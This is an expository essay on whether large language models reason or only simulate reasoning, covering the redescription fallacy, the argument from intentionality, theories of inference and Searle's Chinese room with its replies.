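# Do large language models reason or only simulate reasoning? The argument from intentionality and the functionalist reply

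## The question and the argument from intentionality

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They generate arguments, proofs and plans, and philosophers disagree about whether this is reasoning or an imitation of it, even in simple cases. For example, a user types that every key from the blue ring opens a door on the third floor, and that her key opens no door on the third floor. She asks whether her key is from the blue ring. The model generates the answer "No, because any key from the blue ring would open a door on the third floor."

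The reply is correct and follows from what she typed. If a colleague had given the same answer, most people would readily say he had worked it out. Some philosophers think the model has worked it out too, because it went from two premises to the conclusion they support, and reasoning requires nothing more. Others think reasoning does require more, and they point out that the colleague knows what keys are, was trying to get the answer right, and may be locked out if he is wrong.

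### How a model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, its weight. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the system picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

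Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They give it curated examples of prompts with good responses, then ask people to rank alternative responses and push the model towards the kind people prefer. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter to a neutral predictor.

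A further kind of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that ended correctly more likely in future. In the simplest form of this reinforcement learning, nobody marks the intermediate steps. Models trained this way tend to write out long stretches of working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the chain becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can carry a partial result forward. Millière and Buckner report that this lets a model solve some multi-step problems that it cannot solve in a single pass through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from such later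 training and from extra computation when the models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

### "It only predicts the next token"

A quick argument that large language models do not reason is that developers trained them to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all they do. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on this kind of description in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model asked who first walked on the Moon does not think about the landing but returns the most likely continuation of a sentence about the first person to walk there. In their view, models appear to infer explanations but do not actually infer them.

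Millière and Buckner call the inference from a model's training objective to "all it does" the redescription fallacy, a term they had introduced in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They argue that it ignores later training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of the resulting system. Learning some grammar or arithmetic may help a network predict a large enough body of text, and we have to examine a given network to find out whether it has learned them.

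Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why, if a model is "really" just a token predictor, we shouldn't say that it is really just multiplying arrays of numbers. The usual answer is that its designers optimised it to predict tokens, and the multiplication serves that end. But then later optimisation ought to count too. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers later developed it as one. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company designed it to displace water and seems never to have reworked the basic product for lubrication, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Models resemble Play-Doh, since developers have reworked them to answer questions and give advice.

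This succeeds against the word "only", but it gives less support to the claim that models reason, since a system retrained to please human raters seems to have the function of pleasing them. Training on checkable answers supports that claim better because it selects for correct conclusions, though a system can reach those in more than one way. Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, treats next-token prediction as an engineering fact and adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

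A more careful sceptic can appeal to the training objective without committing the fallacy. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that training rewards a model for matching the statistics of text and doesn't force it to treat logically equivalent prompts alike. If the user had put her two premises in the other order, the answer should stay the same, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that. Højer proposes measuring how much a model's output probabilities shift under such changes. This is the right response, because a model may be able to reason even without a guarantee that it will treat equivalent prompts alike.

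### Intentionality and functionalism

If the quick argument fails, the sceptic needs another reason why a system that draws correct conclusions might still not be reasoning. The usual one is that its states are not about anything. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and the modern discussion goes back to two paragraphs in Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes them in full. Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon has "reference to a content, direction toward an object", and that no physical phenomenon has anything like this feature. In judgement someone affirms or denies something, and in love someone loves something. The object need not exist, since one can admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano called the feature "intentional inexistence", a term that later philosophers have often misread,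 as Crane warns in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*. The argument about language models depends only on the simpler idea that a thought is of or about something.

The word "intentionality" misleads English speakers because it sounds like "intending." Intending to lock the door is a state with intentionality, but so are believing that the door is locked and fearing that it isn't, and neither of those is a plan to do anything. Asking whether a model's states have intentionality is therefore different from asking whether the model has plans.

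Words and pictures are about things too, but their intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on people using or interpreting them. The words "third floor" on a sign refer to the third floor only because people use them that way. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone interpreting it, as a person's thought about the third floor seems to be. Nearly everyone can agree that a model's output has at least derived intentionality, since it means something to the users who read it. The disagreement is over whether the model also has original intentionality. John Searle's Chinese room, the best-known thought experiment in this area, is meant to show that running a program could never supply it.

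Functionalism is the main rival view. It defines a mental state or process by its causes, its effects, and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a lock can be brass or electronic, and it is a lock because it keeps the door shut until someone uses the right key or code. If reasoning is also defined by what it does, it doesn't matter that a model is made of numbers on a chip, provided that the right transitions happen for the right causes. Functionalists are committed to applying this standard, but they need not think that today's models meet it.

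### The argument, premise by premise

The blogger wayfarer, in *What does it Mean to Reason?*, puts nearly the whole sceptical case in one place. The essay starts from Descartes, who thought that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer the meaning of everything said to it, and ends with Heidegger, for whom understanding begins in the fact that things matter to us. AI systems do not mean what they say, wayfarer argues, they do not say things because they are true, and nothing matters to them. The essay calls the whole of this a lack of intentionality, in a sense fuller than Brentano's. It helps to take the bundle apart, because a state could be about something without anybody caring about it. Put as numbered premises, the argument from intentionality runs:

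1. Reasoning is moving from some contents to another because the first support the second.
2. Moving between contents in this way requires
   - (a) grounded meaning: the reasoner's thoughts connect with the things they are about;
   - (b) an aim at truth: the reasoner is trying to get things right, so that a false conclusion is a failure in the reasoner's own terms;
   - (c) care: the outcome matters to the reasoner.
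3. Large language models lack one or more of these.
4. So large language models do not reason. They only simulate reasoning.

Premise 1 depends heavily on what "because" means. On one strict reading, Paul Boghossian's taking condition, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. But both sides can accept some version of the premise, since neither thinks that a sequence of thoughts counts as reasoning merely because one thought came after another.

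The argument is valid, and its form favours its defender because premise 2 lists three requirements, and missing any one of them is enough to fail. A defender who decides that care has nothing to do with reasoning can drop (c) and rely on grounded meaning alone. However, the same requirement must be both necessary for reasoning and missing from models. Showing that reasoning requires grounded meaning and that models care about nothing would not establish the conclusion, since models might have grounded meaning and not need care.

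The opponent must answer all three points, and for each can deny either that reasoning requires it or that models lack it. On grounded meaning, the opponent might hold that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in, without any further link to actual keys, or that the link exists and reaches the model through the people who wrote its training text. On aiming at truth, the opponent might say that following good rules is enough, whatever the reasoner's aim, or that later training has given models something that deserves to be called an aim. On caring, it is more natural to deny that reasoning requires it, though some would argue that a system that pursues goals already has a little of the care the defender wants.

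Because rejecting the argument takes three good answers, someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 per cent sure that the argument fails. In practice the answers are not independent. A functionalist who is right about what reasoning is may have most of an answer to all three. This is why so much of the dispute depends on whether functionalism is true.

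### What engineers mean by "reasoning"

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "reasoning", which in machine learning has come to mean producing intermediate text before a final answer. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, trace this usage to the paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised the chain of thought. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is actually reasoning, but their title says that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues call it "glosslighting" when someone uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while still benefiting from its familiar associations. They do not think a speaker has to intend the effect.

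Højer finds the same looseness in the research literature. One survey of the field defines reasoning first as a cognitive process that uses evidence and logic to reach conclusions, and then as thinking in a logical and systematic way. It then divides reasoning into a formal kind and an informal kind that relies on intuition. Højer concludes that, in practice, the label has become "a function of the format of the model output". Højer would replace it with "inference", which in statistics has the settled meaning of a step from sample data to a generalisation. That would make the engineering papers clearer, but it would not help here, because philosophers already use "inference" for moving from some thoughts to another that they support or seem to support, and whether models do that is what is in dispute.

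In the engineers' sense of the word, models plainly reason, and we can observe them doing it. Millière and Buckner note that some philosophers instead define reasoning as a person revising her beliefs in light of other beliefs. By that definition, models do not reason if they have no beliefs. Each answer follows from the definition chosen, so we learn little about models from either.

Two people who agree to use the word "reasoning" only for what premise 1 describes can still disagree about the keys example. They may disagree about whether the model's "no" depended on how the puzzle's two premises bear on each other or on a likeness to thousands of similar puzzles in the training text. Experiments can provide evidence about this because it concerns what happens inside the model. The two people can also disagree about whether one string of symbols can support another at all when the symbols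 are not about keys, and no experiment will settle that without some theory of meaning.

### Consciousness and usefulness

Whether models are conscious is a separate question from whether they reason. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. This does not settle whether they reason, since many in the same fields accept that people often reason unconsciously. The two questions are connected only through care. If things can matter only to a conscious being, then a model without consciousness does not care about anything, but this would rule out reasoning only if reasoning requires care.

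The argument also does not depend on how useful models are. Floridi and colleagues think models can help people generate hypotheses, as long as someone checks the output. wayfarer, who argues that AI systems do not reason, calls them enormously useful and acknowledges that ChatGPT helped refine the essay.

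## What makes a step in thought an inference

According to premise 1 of the argument from intentionality, a reasoner moves to a conclusion because the premises support it. Much of the recent argument about that "because" concerns one small example in Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012). Boghossian wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He already knows that if it rained last night then the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet, and this affects which shoes he puts on. The inference takes only a moment and very little attention, but it is still something he does.

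Sometimes one thought leads to another without inference. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought triggers the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

Everyone in this debate accepts that an inference needs more than one thought causing another. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith suggests that the thoughts must interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts do that too, since the thought of fun in particular sets him off. We also can't require that the premises support the conclusion, because bad reasoning is still reasoning. Someone who goes from "the streets are wet" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" to "it rained" is reasoning, even though she has made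 a mistake, since a burst pipe could have wet the streets.

### The taking condition

Boghossian thinks the difference is that the person who wakes up takes the rain to support the claim about the streets, whereas the depressive doesn't take his having fun to support the claim about suffering. Under his taking condition, anyone who infers a conclusion q from a premise p must be "taking p to support q and drawing q because of that fact". A thinker who noticed the support only after reaching the conclusion would not meet this condition.

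"Taking" here means representing the premises as supporting the conclusion. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, distinguish this from merely treating the premises as support. Someone who sits down on a chair treats it as strong enough to hold her, though she may have no thought about its strength. Boghossian's critics deny that a reasoner must represent her premises as supporting her conclusion, but they can agree that she treats them that way.

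The condition is mainly meant to explain why we hold people responsible for how they reason, not just for what they believe. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, argues that such responsibility makes sense only if inferring is an action that the thinker controls and does in order to work out what she has reason to believe. Psychologists also call the visual system's automatic computations "inferences", but nobody thinks a person less rational because those computations make two equal lines look unequal in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

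He thinks the condition also explains several smaller facts. We naturally put "so" before a conclusion, and it would be bizarre to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." Deduction seems to be a different kind of inference from merely probable inference, and the difference could be whether the thinker takes her premises to guarantee the conclusion or to make it likely. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even though it follows from them, because no ordinary person can see without a proof that it follows.

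An obvious objection is that people who draw the rain inference don't notice themselves taking one thing to support another. Boghossian answers that the taking is tacit. For example, a new iPhone owner follows explicit rules for unlocking the phone, but soon does it while thinking about other things. The rules still guide her, and she tries to recall them when the phone doesn't respond.

### Carroll's regress

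Lewis Carroll published the classic version of the main objection in 1895, as a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. With the rain in place of Carroll's geometry, it goes like this:

1. The tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet. He doesn't yet accept that the streets are wet, and he asks Achilles why he should.
2. Achilles tells him that if both premises are true, the streets must be wet. The tortoise agrees and adds this to his list as a third premise.
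3. The tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion. He asks why he should accept it on the strength of these three premises.
4. Achilles offers a fourth: if all three are true, the streets must be wet. The tortoise accepts that as well, and the list grows for ever.

The tortoise agrees to everything Achilles asks but never infers anything. If taking the rain to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker still has to go from "these premises support this conclusion" and "the premises are true" to the conclusion. That step is another inference, so the taking condition requires another such belief, and so on.

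Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, turns this into a dilemma about what the taking state represents. If it represents something general, such as that any step of this form is a good one, the thinker must recognise the step about the streets as a case of it, and that looks like an inference. If it represents something specific, that this rain supports this conclusion about these streets, the thinker must derive it from general knowledge, which is again an inference. People can't store these specific states in advance, because they can make endlessly many inferences of the same form. Wright adds that assigning these tasks to unconscious systems inside the person doesn't help, because those systems can't complete an infinite series of tasks either.

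Boghossian once thought these problems had no solution. In his 2018 paper he asks separately how a thinker gets into the taking state and how that state then leads her to the conclusion, and he sketches an answer to each question. She gets into the state by intuition: she has a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true, and she needn't infer that from anything. To explain how the state leads her to the conclusion, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention is general and conditional, and it controls what he does without his inferring anything.

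The appeal to intuition is plausible for the simplest logical steps, but less plausible for McHugh and Way's example of a detective who takes fingerprints on a weapon to show that the butler did it. We would ordinarily infer that connection from more general beliefs. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, accepts a taking condition but thinks intuitions are the wrong kind of state to satisfy it. He imagines Tom, who believes that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and that anyone so marked will soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will die soon. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so they are evidence for Tom's conclusion, and they seem so to him. His conclusion is still unjustified, because he has no good reason to take the spots as evidence. Valaris concludes that taking has to be a state that can itself be justified or unjustified, like a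 belief and unlike a mere impression.

In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the tennis player does make an inference. The player believes the ball is coming to his left, and that belief combines with his conditional intention to produce the intention to hit a backhand now. This has the form of an inference even though he has no time to think it through. Smithies claims to have shown only that nobody has given a clear example of Boghossian's idea, not that the idea is incoherent.

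Wright has an objection that holds even if the tennis example succeeds. If a taking state can lead someone to a conclusion without a further taking, then some rational transitions don't satisfy the taking condition, and it is hard to see why the step from the rain to the wet streets couldn't be one of them. Boghossian can reply only by pointing to something that taking alone explains, so his reply depends largely on his other arguments.

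### Inference without taking

McHugh and Way think none of those arguments works. They say we can explain why it is bizarre to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so" by supposing only that a rational person doesn't infer something while believing that her premises fail to support it. She needn't believe that they do support it. It is equally bizarre to say "It rained, but I have no reason to believe that it rained", yet they point out that if every belief required believing that one has a reason for it, nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things. They also point out that people often reason with no view about whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or merely make it likely. As for Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever stops us from simply seeing that it follows from the axioms could also stop us from inferring it.

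Smithies argues that the taking condition doesn't even separate inference from association. Suppose the depressive takes his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this state causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He obviously hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain. But if a taking state can produce a belief by association, it could have produced the belief about suffering the same way. He would then have met the condition without inferring anything, unless the condition's "because" already means the kind of causing that inference involves, and nobody has explained what kind that is.

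The condition also seems too demanding. When a toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!", Smithies says, she knows who is there, and it is hard to see how except by inference. She presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian suggests that children acquire a simple version of the concept at around three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality, but this toddler is younger. Adults also sometimes infer without noticing. Someone goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain and wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride. Boghossian would describe this as a sudden intuition with a causal history. Smithies replies that the sleeper knows it only because she already knew the forecast and knew her friend, and we would expect this dependence if she had inferred it.

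Wright proposes replacing the taking condition with what he calls the Simple Proposal. A thinker infers that the streets are wet if her reason for accepting this is that she accepts the premises. She needn't also represent the premises as reasons. Similarly, someone can go to the kitchen for the reasons that she wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, without also thinking that these are good reasons for going. Wright adds that someone who regularly failed to act on her supposed beliefs and desires, though free to do so, would not really have them. In the same way, he thinks, nobody could have the relevant thoughts without mostly conforming to the basic rules of inference, even though people don't consult those rules.

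Wright admits a difficulty with people who regularly reason from "If it rained, the streets are wet" and "It didn't rain" to "The streets aren't wet." They seem to be inferring, but the reasoning is fallacious, so conforming to that pattern can't be part of what it takes to have the thoughts. He doesn't explain why their premises count as their reasons, and he doubts that anyone can give a scientific account of what it is to act for a reason.

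### Bare and rich inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, try to give such an account of inference. They set aside the question of when a conclusion is justified and ask what kind of psychological process inference is. They define a bare inferential transition as a step from one mental state to another that meets three requirements:

- Both states have parts arranged somewhat as words are in a sentence.
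- A rule built into the thinker's mental architecture connects them, and it applies because of how the parts are arranged.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

A rule is built into a system if, all else being equal, the system produces a state that fits the rule's "then" part whenever it contains one that fits the "if" part. This avoids Carroll's regress because the thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or even represent it.

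The rule must also be a logical one. An engineer could build a system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet." The system would be following a rule, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wouldn't count this as inference, because the rule concerns rain and streets in particular. The rule they have in mind is modus ponens, which goes from any p, together with "if p then q", to q. So when a person goes straight from the rain to the wet streets, the step is an association unless they also draw on the thought that if it is raining, the streets are wet.

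Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think we can tell inferences from associations by what changes them. If someone learns that bananas are red and that an elaborate prank had fooled her, she stops inferring "this is yellow" from "this is a banana". An association doesn't respond to evidence like that. To break an association between two things, she has to encounter each repeatedly without the other.

They argue that people make bare inferential transitions unconsciously, citing an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds, long enough to read it. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds between masking images, so that participants weren't aware of seeing it. This made q easier for them to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p became no easier to process. So the effect appeared for the valid inference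 from p to q, but not for the fallacy of inferring p from q. If reading the conditional had simply led participants to associate p with q, the effect should have appeared in both directions.

This is good evidence against a two-way association but weaker evidence for unconscious inference. Reading "if p then q" might set up an association that runs only from p to q, and finding q easier to process is not the same as coming to believe it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a 2011 study by Handley and colleagues, in which people read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They were faster and more accurate at judging whether it followed. When a valid argument led to an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, the conflict made their judgements of believability slower and less accurate but hardly affected their judgements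 of logic. People seem to draw the logical conclusion automatically, even when asked about something else.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a bare inferential transition already involves an implicit kind of taking. To account for the explicit kind, they add rich inferential transitions, which the person is also disposed to endorse, meaning that she is disposed to think "it rained, therefore the streets are wet." They imagine a logician who holds that modus ponens is invalid. She still moves from the premises to the conclusion that the streets are wet, but her transition is bare rather than rich because she would reject the step if she considered it.

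### Weaker standards

Millière and Buckner describe two less demanding views. One is Nicholas Shea's, which distinguishes content-specific computations, valid only because of the particular things they are about, from non-content-specific ones, which apply the same procedure whatever they are about. A model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" performs a content-specific computation, whereas a system that applies modus ponens to rain, bananas and invented words performs a non-content-specific one. Bare inferential transitions are also non-content-specific, but Shea's distinction doesn't require sentence-like states or rules of logic.

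Buckner sets an even lower minimum for inference because he wants it to include animals. An animal might decide what to do by judging how similar its situation is to others, using something like a mental map and rough rules that work well in its environment. Buckner counts this as inference if it is flexible enough.

Kornblith uses an example to show what a theory of animal reasoning has to explain. A frog will snap at a rolling metal pellet as if it were a fly, every time someone rolls one. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns from experience that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts this change in behaviour as reasoning, but Boghossian doesn't, because he doubts that the plover could have chosen to do otherwise.

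### Applying the standards to a language model

Suppose a user tells a model that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet. The model then generates "So the streets are wet." Whether this was an inference depends on which account of inference is right.

| Account | What makes the step an inference | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian's taking condition | The thinker represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and draws it because of that | Represent the support, and reach the conclusion because of that representation |
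| Wright's Simple Proposal | The thinker accepts the conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises | Accept the premises, and accept the conclusion for that reason |
| Rich inferential transitions | A built-in logical rule produces the step, and the thinker is disposed to endorse it | Apply the rule, and be disposed to think "it rained, therefore the streets are wet" |
| Bare inferential transitions | A built-in logical rule produces the step | Apply the rule to sentence-like internal states |
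| Shea's non-content-specific computation | The same procedure applies whatever the premises are about | Use one procedure for rain and for invented words |
| Buckner's lower bound | A flexible procedure produces the step, with no need for logic or sentence-like states | Use a procedure that carries over to new cases, beyond memorised pairs of inputs and outputs |

The model's use of "so" is very little evidence that it has made an inference. Boghossian treats the word as a sign that a person takes her premises to support her conclusion, while McHugh and Way think it may mark only that she is making an inference. A model could produce the word whether or not it is doing either of these things, because human writers put "so" in places like this. To satisfy Boghossian's taking condition, the model would need an internal state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, and that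 state would have to produce the conclusion.

Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason: we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At most, he says, we blame the people who design, build or use them. This is a weak reason to deny that models reason, but Boghossian uses it only to pick out the kind of inference that matters in epistemology, and he doesn't mind if others use the word more widely. Smithies points out that toddlers and animals act for reasons although nobody holds them responsible. If that is right, the fact that nobody blames a model doesn't show that it lacks reasons for its conclusions.

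A model without beliefs would fail the more demanding accounts. Wright's view makes it harder to settle in advance whether a model has beliefs, because he thinks that conforming to basic rules of inference is part of having the thoughts involved. If a model seldom concluded from the two premises that the streets are wet, we would have to doubt that it had accepted the premises. A model that reliably draws this conclusion has met one of the conditions for accepting them, though there may be others.

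A language model's internal states may not have the right format for bare inferential transitions. They are long lists of numbers, and it is not obvious that they have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. It matters less that nobody programmed modus ponens into the model, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a built-in rule by what the system would do when nothing interferes. A rule learned in training could meet that definition. Researchers have found circuits in some trained networks that apply a rule regardless of content, but Millière and Buckner leave open whether these count as bare inferential transitions.

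Mistakes don't settle the matter either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind can have a built-in rule and still often fail to follow it, because of memory limits, for example. A mind can also conform to a rule it doesn't have. If a model handles the rain example but fails when the premises are about invented creatures, the natural explanation is a content-specific association. But people also accept invalid arguments more often when they find the conclusions believable, so familiar content can override a rule that a mind does have. Anyone who excuses a model's errors this way should say what interfered and show that the model succeeds once the interference is removed, because otherwise no error could count against the model.

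Many everyday inferences aren't deductions. The philosopher Mark Richard, whom Boghossian quotes, gives the example of finding that a light won't go on and concluding that he probably pulled out a wire while changing the bulb. This is inference to the best explanation, also called abduction. Floridi and colleagues think that models only appear to make such inferences, and they attribute the appearance to training text full of explanations that people worked out.

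That could well be true of the light bulb, since people have written a great deal about faulty lights, and the step would then be content-specific. An experimenter could test this by describing an invented machine, saying which faults cause which symptoms, and then changing one symptom so that a different fault becomes the best explanation. If the model keeps switching to the right fault across many such machines, it would be hard to argue that it is only repeating explanations from its training text.

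Floridi and colleagues could still say that the model doesn't take the symptoms to support its explanation. But Richard thinks people don't always do this either. In his light bulb example, an unconscious process gives him the conclusion, which he can then check or give up. Boghossian objects that this makes him responsible for keeping the belief but not for the reasoning that led to it. If Richard is right about people, a model could infer an explanation without representing the evidence as supporting it. On Boghossian's view, even a model that passed the test with the invented machines might not be inferring anything.

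## Searle's Chinese room and original intentionality

The accounts of inference compared so far all assume that a reasoner's states have contents. The step from the rain to the wet streets is an inference only if one thought is about rain and the other is about streets. John Searle devised the Chinese room to show that no computer program could by itself give a machine thoughts about anything.

### The man in the room

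*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script" containing general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI claimed that such a program literally understands the story.

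To test the claim, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and to him Chinese writing is just meaningless squiggles. Someone locks him in a room and gives him three things:

1. a batch of Chinese writing;
2. a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone;
3. a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back.

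He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program. After a while the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. Searle concludes that a computer running the program understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

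Suppose someone passes the puzzle about the blue key ring into the room in Chinese, and Searle hands back the correct answer and explanation. He has reasoned about which symbols to hand back, but not about keys. If a language model is like Searle in the room, it hasn't reasoned about keys either.

### From the story to an argument

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the argument in steps:

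1. Programs are syntactic, meaning that they consist of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the story supports premise 3. Searle assumes premise 1 because it states what a program is and premise 2 because it seems obvious. He thinks premise 3 needs little support because it is a logical truth, but he gives a second argument for it. The man in the room decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window treats them as stock market predictions. Searle argues that the symbols have no meaning of their own because people can interpret them in endlessly many ways.

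Critics reply that a running program is more than syntax, because the computer running it is a physical system in which some events cause others. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. Searle answers that defenders of strong AI can't appeal to the physics of the machine, because they think the right program would produce a mind on any hardware. He is right, but they can still appeal to the pattern of causes and effects that any hardware must have to run the program. Functionalists think such a pattern might be all there is to thinking.

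Searle also limits his conclusion to the claim that running a program isn't enough for thinking. He denies that he has tried to prove that computers can't think, and he leaves open whether we could build a thinking system out of other materials. A sceptic who wants to show that language models lack grounded meaning therefore needs the further premise that they have nothing relevant besides their programs. Searle believed this about ordinary computers, but the Chinese room doesn't establish it.

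### The systems reply

Many critics say that the whole system understands Chinese, and that this system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. On this view, the man is only one part of it, like a computer's central processor. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is only a part of him.

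If Searle memorises the rules and still doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nobody does. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, although we may be unable to solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the rules to someone with multiple personalities. Cole imagines people asking Searle in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast. The answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories play no role in producing them. So if anybody understands the questions, it isn't Searle. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin thinks Searle has never adequately answered it.

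Searle reasonably asks these critics why we should believe in this second mind. The only evidence for it is that the system produces the right symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether that is good enough. Searle adds that by this standard we would have to say that the stomach understands things, since we can describe it as processing information too. That comparison seems unfair, because a stomach can't hold a conversation. Still, the systems reply only blocks Searle's inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, and gives us no reason to think that the system does understand.

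### The robot reply

Another reply is that the computer needs a body. If we put it in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, its symbols would depend on what is in front of the robot and would affect what the robot does. Searle says this already concedes his main point, since it adds something to the program. He also thinks the addition doesn't help. If he were inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would only have been given more symbols.

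Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program isn't enough, but he thought Searle's answer to the robot reply was a mistake. It shows at most that symbols don't get their meaning from a causal connection that runs through a man in the robot's head. Other causal connections might give them meaning, although Fodor admitted that we don't know which. Tim Crane similarly argues that the man in the room can't understand Chinese, but that the room's symbols might begin to mean something if the outside world had some effect on the room.

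Many philosophers are sympathetic to some version of this reply. They disagree with Searle less than it first appears, since both sides accept premise 3 and differ over what has to be added to syntax. Stevan Harnad thinks that symbols need a connection to the world through sensing and moving, and that even a robot with this connection would lack the feeling of understanding. Language models learn mostly from text, so whether they have any such connection is a difficult question, known as the symbol grounding problem.

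### The brain simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. It seems odd to deny that this system understands Chinese if we think she does. In reply, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in her brain. When he has turned the right valves, the answer comes out in Chinese. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but lack its power to cause mental states.

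The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle relies on different evidence in the water-pipe example. In the original story, he could tell us from his own point of view that he understood nothing. But the man with the valves is only helping the system to run, and we have no report from the point of view of the pipes, so the only evidence is that we find it hard to believe plumbing could understand anything. Ray Kurzweil notes that we could say the same about brains, because the chemicals that pass between neurons are meaningless too.

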